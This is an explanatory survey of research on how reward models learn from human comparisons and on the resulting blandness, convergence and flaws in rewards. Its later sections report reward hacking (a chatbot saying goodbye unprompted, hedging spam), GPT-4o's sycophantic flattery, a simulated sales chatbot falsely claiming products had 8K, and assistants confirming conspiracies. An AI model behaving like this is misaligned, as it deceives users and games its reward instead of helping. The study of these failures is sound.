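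A reward model can infer how much better one answer is than another from a rater's choices only because she sometimes picks the worse one. If she always picked the better answer, her choices would show only the order of the answers, not the size of the difference between them.

Large gaps in quality are hard to measure. An answer that is 5 points better than a poor one loses to it in about one comparison in 149, and an answer that is 6 points better loses in about one in 404, so it takes many comparisons to tell those rates apart. If a rater compares the two strong answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, which is easy to detect. Comparing excellent answers with poor ones therefore gives a reward model little information about differences among the excellent ones.

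Random variation can also be harmless when the comparisons come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by their average value if each answer's value varies around its average independently and in the same way. This condition fails when some answers divide people more than others.

### Ranking by average win rate

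Most training data combine comparisons from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from that input, such as who the judge is, what day it is and which instructions she was following.

With hidden context, a reward model provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen rival. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

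Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the answer with the higher win rate gets the higher reward. When the model fits the data as well as possible, slightly raising or lowering one answer's reward can't improve the fit. This is true only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. Since the predicted win rate rises with the reward, a higher actual win rate requires a higher reward.

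Consider three answers to the same question, and suppose each user always picks the one she values more.

| Answer | Value to 60% of users | Value to the other 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 60% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 20% |

Suppose option A has a higher average value than B or C, and most users prefer it to either one. A reward model can still rank B first, because everyone prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank options incorrectly even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair.

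B wins because nobody dislikes it much. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favors "breadth of acceptability", and they cite a classic criticism that this "can systematically advantage bland responses over distinctive ones".

But the result depends on the rivals. If an answer worth 8 to everyone replaces C, A still wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins only 20%. A comparison works like an acceptance decision, with the rival's value as the bar. Weak rivals set a low bar, which favors answers with little spread, and strong rivals set a high one.

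Language models produce a lot of near-duplicates, and these also affect the ranking, even when the users' values stay the same. If the raters saw nine rewordings of C, B's win rate would rise to 94% while A's stayed at 60%. If they instead saw ten versions of A and one each of B and C, A would rank first, with 52% to B's 45%.

Halpern and colleagues add that many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This would put A first in the example, since A wins both of its contests. But it also treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one, so it discards information about how much people disagree.

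### Why a strong need can lose to a mild preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how the win rate treats very high and very low values. When users choose without error, it equals

$$E_u\!\left[F_u(v_u(y))\right]$$

where $v_u(y)$ is the answer's value to user $u$ and $F_u$ turns that value into the share of answers she values less. Each user in effect reports a percentile. If values follow a bell curve, an answer two standard deviations above a user's average beats 97.7% of rivals, and one four standard deviations above beats 99.997%. The first two standard deviations add 48 percentage points to the win rate, and the next two add about 2.

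The same compression applies to terrible answers. If an otherwise average answer is disastrous for 2% of users, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49%.

Their main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose that 80% of users value the other content 0.1 points more, while 20% need the aid information and value it 5 points more. On average, including it is better by

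$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$$

If every user picks what she prefers, the aid information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower than the other content. If the assistant was equally likely to give either before training, then after training with $\lambda = 0.1$ it would mention the grant in about one in a million answers.

This outcome requires people to choose consistently even when they hardly care. If their choices instead followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as the rewards, high-income users would pick the other content only 52.5% of the time, and the aid information would win 58% of all comparisons. The aid information would lose overall if high-income users rejected it more than 62.5% of the time. They probably would, because people can easily recognize which option is better even when the difference matters little to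 them. A student who knows he can't get a grant is sure that a paragraph about it is useless to him, although skipping it takes only a few seconds.

There is also a case for compressing differences in how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a reward model followed average value, a small group could override everyone else by caring enough, or by exaggerating if the model were trained on ratings.

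Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the averages from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where people disagree. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick an assistant, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked answers by the low end of their predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, and it was nearly as accurate on helpfulness.

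Ranking answers by the low end of their scores makes sense for dangerous requests, but for a poem it would penalize the answers that some people love and others don't.

### The worst case

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average value an assistant can lose because of all this. They put every user's utility for an answer between 0 and 1, and assume that each user's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

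$$P(\text{user prefers } x \text{ to } y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

A higher $\beta$ means that users choose the better answer more reliably. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any assistant could achieve, divided by the average utility of the assistant the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average utility that was possible.

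If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. An alternative to reward models called Nash learning from human feedback achieves $D$ exactly. A reward model's distortion is at most $D^2$ if the assistant is free to move as far as it likes from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$.

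| $\beta$ | How often a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one | Nash learning | Reward model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable, since their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel.

A population much like the niche audience in Besbes and colleagues' model shows why some loss is unavoidable. With $\beta$ at 4.6, suppose 2.3% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 97.7% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair of answers splits the users 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023 and the others 0.0098, but the comparisons don't show this difference.

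When the assistant has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice, a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the two answers in a pair aren't chosen independently. In the construction behind the exponential result, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the assistant can hardly ever give, so the reward model scores the two remaining answers mainly by how often they beat the popular one. A tiny minority loves one of them, which wins it a few extra comparisons. The assistant then gives that answer to everybody, and the majority gets nothing from it. Pooled comparisons can therefore cause high distortion by overserving a minority as well as by producing bland answers.

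Nash learning treats training as a game instead of fitting a reward model. Two players each choose a mix of answers, and users' comparisons decide who wins. In equilibrium, the chosen mix wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the assistant could produce. That includes the mix with the highest average utility, so the equilibrium mix's average utility can't be too far below the maximum. A reward model only ensures that an answer does well against the other answers that happened to be in the data.

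In the example with three answers, Nash learning would always give A, however many rewordings of C the raters saw. But if all users choose without error in the college example, it would leave out the aid information, as a reward model would, because 80% of users vote against it. Nash learning keeps weak alternatives from affecting the result, but it doesn't recover how strongly anyone prefers an answer. Its guarantee also covers only the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to subgroups.

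These are all worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward models do when the comparisons come from the assistant's own typical answers, which is closer to common practice.

### A taste for familiar text

The theory shows that comparisons can favor bland answers, but it doesn't show that they have made real assistants bland. One line of evidence comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people who compare answers systematically favor familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and what is easy to read.

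To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, they used how probable a base model found the text. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training on human preferences.) They then estimated the weight $\alpha$ in

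$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero, so raters found the more predictable answer more helpful.

Training on such a reward makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\lambda}$, with $\gamma = 1+\alpha/\lambda$. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the assistant was originally twice as likely to tell one of them. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6, so the assistant becomes $2^6 = 64$ times as likely to tell that joke as the other. Unlike the Borda effect, this would happen even if all raters had the same taste.

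The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The researchers measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates can't be used in it directly. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be better because it is clearer or more complete. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of the preference for familiar text is therefore probably a preference for competent writing.

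Training on preferences can also remove variety that nobody objects to. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. People have no real preference between them, but the trained assistant may use one nearly every time. If 52% of raters happen to choose one synonym and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the assistant becomes about 3,000 times as likely to use it as the other.

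Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable by asking for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its previous level, and an AI judge rated the quality as comparable. Human raters also saw more variety, scoring pairs of jokes at 3.01 instead of 1.83 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). But simply asking for five jokes already reached 2.93 in the same human study, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did no better than asking for many answers.

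Repetition can have causes other than preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, which found that a model kept most of its variety after learning from example answers but lost it after training on preferences. But it also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are more varied than the human text they should resemble.

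### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that assistants have converged. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations, from more than 70 language models. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

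Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed much of the same data and found the evidence weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with a baseline of about 0.1, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. But any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

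Some convergence remains after this correction, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The river is as dominant as Jiang and colleagues suggested, appearing in 90% of the original models' answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and in 80.5% of answers from 15 more recent models. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so human writers might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

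Rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so it is unclear how much of the added variety a reader would notice.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and checked how well the scores of six leading reward models matched the average rating. The match was considerably worse for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about. This is partly a statistical effect, because any imperfect score correlates less well with ratings when the ratings are close together. But an assistant that already writes well mostly produces answers of similar quality, so a good reward model matters most for training there.

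### Low variety and low quality

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer could still be giving an excellent one. Base models are more varied than trained assistants partly because they make more mistakes. In an early test with one model, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version was 3.15 times as diverse, while the trained version scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

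Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured variety only among answers that were good enough. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as different if they produced different results. Valid programs from models trained on preferences were less varied than those from base models, but the preference-trained models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones overall.

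For instance, if 20 of a base model's 100 programs work and all 20 are different, it offers 20 usable ideas. If 80 of a trained model's programs work and half of them are repeats, it offers 40. The trained models also did better on 100 creative writing prompts, where an AI judge graded the quality of the stories.

This result is good evidence that preference training doesn't simply trade quality for sameness. In the programming test, though, "good enough" was a low bar, so a clever program and a trivial one counted equally. The result shows that trained models give people more acceptable options, but not whether they give them more excellent ones.

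Whether preference training helps may depend on how people use the assistant. Suppose a base model's story ideas average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a preference-trained model's average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who asks for one idea is much better off with the trained model. Someone who asks for ten and keeps the best can expect about 8.1 from the base model and 7.8 from the trained one, assuming normally distributed scores and independent ideas. To find out whether preference training has made real assistants' best answers worse, researchers would need people to rate many answers from the same model before and after training, and compare the top few percent instead of the averages.

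## Rewarding excellent answers instead of acceptable ones

The best few percent of answers also matter during training. The harder developers train an assistant against a reward model, the more its answers come from the small group that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model can't distinguish excellent answers from good ones, training can't favor the excellent ones, and if it scores the excellent ones lower, training harder against it makes the assistant worse.

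### Why errors about the best answers cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much these errors matter. In their model, an answer's quality is its percentile among the answers the assistant gave before training, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The reward model's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put answers in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the answer that gets score $u$, and let $\lambda$ again set the penalty for moving away from the original assistant. After training, the assistant's average quality is

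$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

This is also the trained assistant's win rate, the chance that its answer beats one from the original assistant. The factor $e^{u/\lambda}$ gives high scores more weight, especially when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the top tenth of scores gets 86% of the weight.

The table applies the formula to a reward model that is always right, one that reverses the order of the worse half of answers, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

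| $\lambda$ | Always right | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (light training) | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.05 (hard training) | 95% | 95% | 55% |

A reward model that confuses bad answers with terrible ones does almost no harm, because a trained assistant rarely gives either. When the reward model misjudges the better half of answers, the assistant's win rate rises at first, as training moves it away from bad answers. The win rate then falls back toward 50%, as the assistant increasingly gives the answers that the reward model most overrates. The reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

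Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to rank only the best answers correctly. In their calculations, ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for nearly ideal results. The formula may even understate how much errors at the top matter, because a win rate, like the Borda count, doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

### Rubrics built from two great answers

To rank great answers correctly, a reward model needs examples of them, and the assistant in training rarely produces any. Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models, but a reward model trained on another model's answers may learn to recognize that model's style instead of the answers' quality. When Zhang's team added 5,000 such answers to the training data of an ordinary reward model, it became no better at guiding the assistant.

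They used rubrics instead. Each rubric lists yes-or-no criteria for answering one particular request, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. Like an acceptance, each criterion is all-or-nothing, but a list of easy and hard criteria can distinguish several levels of quality.

Two great answers may still meet every criterion and tie. Another language model then compares them, looks for a difference that matters, and adds it to the rubric. In a medical example, two answers tied until the model added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. If the earlier criteria had a total weight of 6 and the new one has a weight of 3, the score of the answer that didn't mention imaging falls from 1 to 0.67. The method can then rescore all the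 candidates and compare the new top two.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with rubrics refined in different ways. They measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant built on the same model. To refine the rubrics, they used "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" version, they used 16 answers per request from a range of strong models. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with the judge about which of two answers was better.

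| Rubrics | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing one pair of great answers raised agreement with the judge by 5.5 percentage points on stronger answers and barely changed it on weaker ones, which fits the theory. But the diverse rubrics produced the best assistant even though they agreed with the judge slightly less on stronger answers than the rubrics from four great pairs did. Accuracy on stronger answers therefore can't explain all of the gain.

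Even the best rubrics agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the pairs of stronger answers, with ties counted as errors. These "stronger" answers came from Qwen3-8B, so the test was whether the rubrics could tell apart a small model's ordinary answers. It's unclear how well the method would work on answers that an expert would call excellent.

The judge was GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the judge could not affect the comparison. But some of the improvement may come from matching GPT-4.1's preferences more closely. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, is a better check. The score there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones, which is a smaller relative gain than in the win rate but suggests that the answers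 did improve.

Better rubrics also delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. The assistant's win rate peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair, while it began to decline much later with the diverse rubrics.

### The case for coarser scores

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models already make too many distinctions. One of their examples is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

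An *oversensitive* reward model gives different scores to equally good answers. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, Skywork V1 scored correct answers above wrong ones 99.2% of the time, but it gave equally good answers roughly equal scores only 42.4% of the time. Ordinary tests of reward models mostly miss this fault because they always treat one answer as better.

To fix this, they group answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. They score each answer several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. Two answers can go in the same group if their scores probably differ by less than a set amount. Every answer in a group then gets the same reward, which is the group's rank.

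To test whether this helps, the researchers built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training comparisons, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". An assistant trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Its reply to a riddle ended up with "possibly" in nearly every sentence. An assistant trained on grouped scores hedged less and settled on a sensible reply.

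They also tried four existing reward models on math and instruction-following tasks. Grouped scores did better than raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and did significantly worse in none.

Zhang and colleagues agree with Viswanathan and colleagues that current reward models rank good answers badly, but they disagree about whether to improve the models' fine distinctions among those answers or discard them. In the percentile model, if a reward model ranks the better half of answers perfectly, very hard training brings the win rate close to 100%. If it reverses their order, the win rate falls to 50%. If it treats them all as equal, the assistant gives answers from anywhere in the better half and wins 75% of the time.

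Purely random errors within the better half would also lead to an average win rate of 75%, so they would do no more harm than ties. Fine distinctions become worse than ties when the errors follow a pattern that training can exploit, such as a preference for hedging. Coarse scores protect against such errors, but they also prevent training from finding the best answers.

How serious that drawback is depends on the task. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that answers fall into a limited number of classes, and that people can't perceive a real difference between answers in the same class. That is natural for math problems, where one correct result is as good as another, and their main tests used tasks whose answers a program can check. The assumption is less convincing for a story or a piece of advice, where a reader might see many levels of quality. The method can keep several groups, but only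 if the reward model's scores are reliable enough to separate them. The researchers acknowledge that coarser rewards could lower a model's peak ability by slowing its learning. Grouping can also blur distinctions that matter. With one of the four reward models, it reduced the chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one from 97.0% to 82.6%.

### A reward that flattens above a bar

Developers can also keep a continuous score but make improvements count for less once an answer is good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference answer with score $r_0$ and replace the reward $r(y)$ with

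$$\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r_0)}}$$

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the fraction is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. If we count an answer as accepted when a person prefers it to the reference, the new reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of acceptance.

The table shows how much more likely the better of two answers becomes after training, if the assistant was equally likely to give either one before and $\lambda$ is 1.

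| Chance of beating the reference | Raw reward | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 11 times | 10 times |
| 50% and 90% | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10 times | 1.01 times |

Both rewards give a strong incentive to improve a poor answer, but only the raw reward still gives one when the answer is already very good. Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that if the reference is good, a person would see little difference between an answer that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time, and a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably either.

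This approach deliberately accepts the limitation in claim (a), that acceptance ignores how far an item exceeds the bar, but it sets the bar high. For helpfulness, the reference is at about the 85th percentile of the original assistant's answers to the same request, so few answers clear it at first. As the assistant improves, more of its answers clear the reference, and the reward distinguishes less between them. A developer who wanted further improvement would have to raise the reference.

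The flattening also helps when an answer has to meet several standards at once. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two answers tie when their raw rewards are added, because excellence on one standard makes up for weakness on the other. With the transformed rewards, the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely as the other. Favoring balance makes sense when one of the standards is safety, but less sense for a story, which can be superb because of its plot even if its descriptions are plain.

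A later comparison had mixed results for this reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward. Another AI then compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before this stage of training. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons, so training had made its answers much worse. The model trained on the log-sigmoid reward won 47.6%, slightly worse than before training. The best model won 70.8% and was trained on the probability itself, without the logarithm, which limits the reward at both ends.

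But rescaling the raw rewards to lie between 0 and 1 did nearly as well, at 67.0%. Rescaling preserves the relative differences among good answers, so much of the benefit may come from keeping rewards small rather than from ignoring those differences. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also raised the win rate. Both changes make training less aggressive, which protects against a bad reward model but also limits improvement when the reward model is good.

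### Heart reactions at Meta

Another way to reward excellent answers is to use feedback that people give only when an answer delights them. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and added it to Meta's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

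Hearts seemed like a good signal because new users who gave them to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and this link was stronger than for thumbs-up. The reward model also forecast hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often people left hearts.

In a live test, Han and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot, trained with different weights on hearts, with one trained without them.

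| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also started saying goodbye for no reason. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

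The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. A user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits the last message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since a question keeps the conversation open.

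A reaction can be rare without being a good sign of excellence. Only 0.1% of messages get a heart, but people give hearts for warmth and gratitude more than for quality. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalized the chatbot for correctly refusing a harmful request, since few people give a heart to a refusal. Requiring a stronger reaction of this kind selects messages that provoke stronger feelings, much as ranking tweets by replies favors provocative ones.

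The yes-or-no form of the feedback seems to have been a smaller problem. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues split existing pairwise comparisons into single answers, each labeled "preferred" or "not preferred". A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the comparisons. However, the labels came from people who had seen both answers, so they may have been more informative than reactions to an answer on its own.

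As a possible fix, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. The helpfulness reward would still have to determine whether an answer was any good.

### Thumbs and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the assistant markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

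Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

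The checks before the release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Since this test relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, it could hardly reveal that the approval was misleading. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

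A stricter measure of approval would probably not have helped. Someone who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant may well give the conversation the highest rating on any scale, but they might give it the lowest if the plan fails a year later.

### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried changing when people give feedback. They argue that a rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next. An assistant can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. If people rate it after learning the outcome, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

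Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer, played by a language model, who was choosing among three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the specifications. After talking to the chatbot and deciding what to buy, the language model judged which of two such conversations had been more helpful. For one version of the chatbot, it judged right after deciding, while for the other it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

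Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by describing the product misleadingly, as long as the predicted outcome doesn't depend on the description.

When the simulated customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the customers gave feedback after the outcome, it learned to say that none of the three televisions had 8K resolution.

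Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's. The regret rate comes from buyers' choices to keep or return the product.

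| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher than the other one, so a developer who had only these ratings could not have picked the better chatbot. For the misleading chatbot, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions, so even its highest ratings were a poor guide to which conversations had helped.

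The experiment was much simpler than real life. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the outcome was a message about whether the product met one requirement. That kind of hindsight is good at exposing failures, but it doesn't distinguish a television that meets the requirement from one the customer will love for ten years. Having people judge later doesn't raise the standard they apply, so a developer who wants excellent recommendations would also need to ask how good the outcome was. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simulation would be harder when consequences unfold over many steps, as with career or medical advice.

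### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. An AI classifier rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for such moral judgments in one in 2,100, and for such actions in one in 6,000.

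In one common pattern, the assistant wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. In another, it confirmed users' suspicions about conspiracies. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to the answers.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average in all three categories. This doesn't prove that the risky answers caused the approval, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. But if people disliked such answers, we would expect lower ratings.

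A reward model trained on broader feedback did not have the same bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were risky.

The share of thumbs-up was below average where there were signs of harm, meaning that people appeared to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that weren't theirs. Some of these people sent a message the assistant had written, then came back to say that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

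This apparent reversal between momentary approval and later judgment rests on a weaker comparison than the one in the shopping experiment, because it involves different conversations rather than the same people rating the same advice twice. The classifier also identified harm partly from expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are to be expected. The group leaves out people who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

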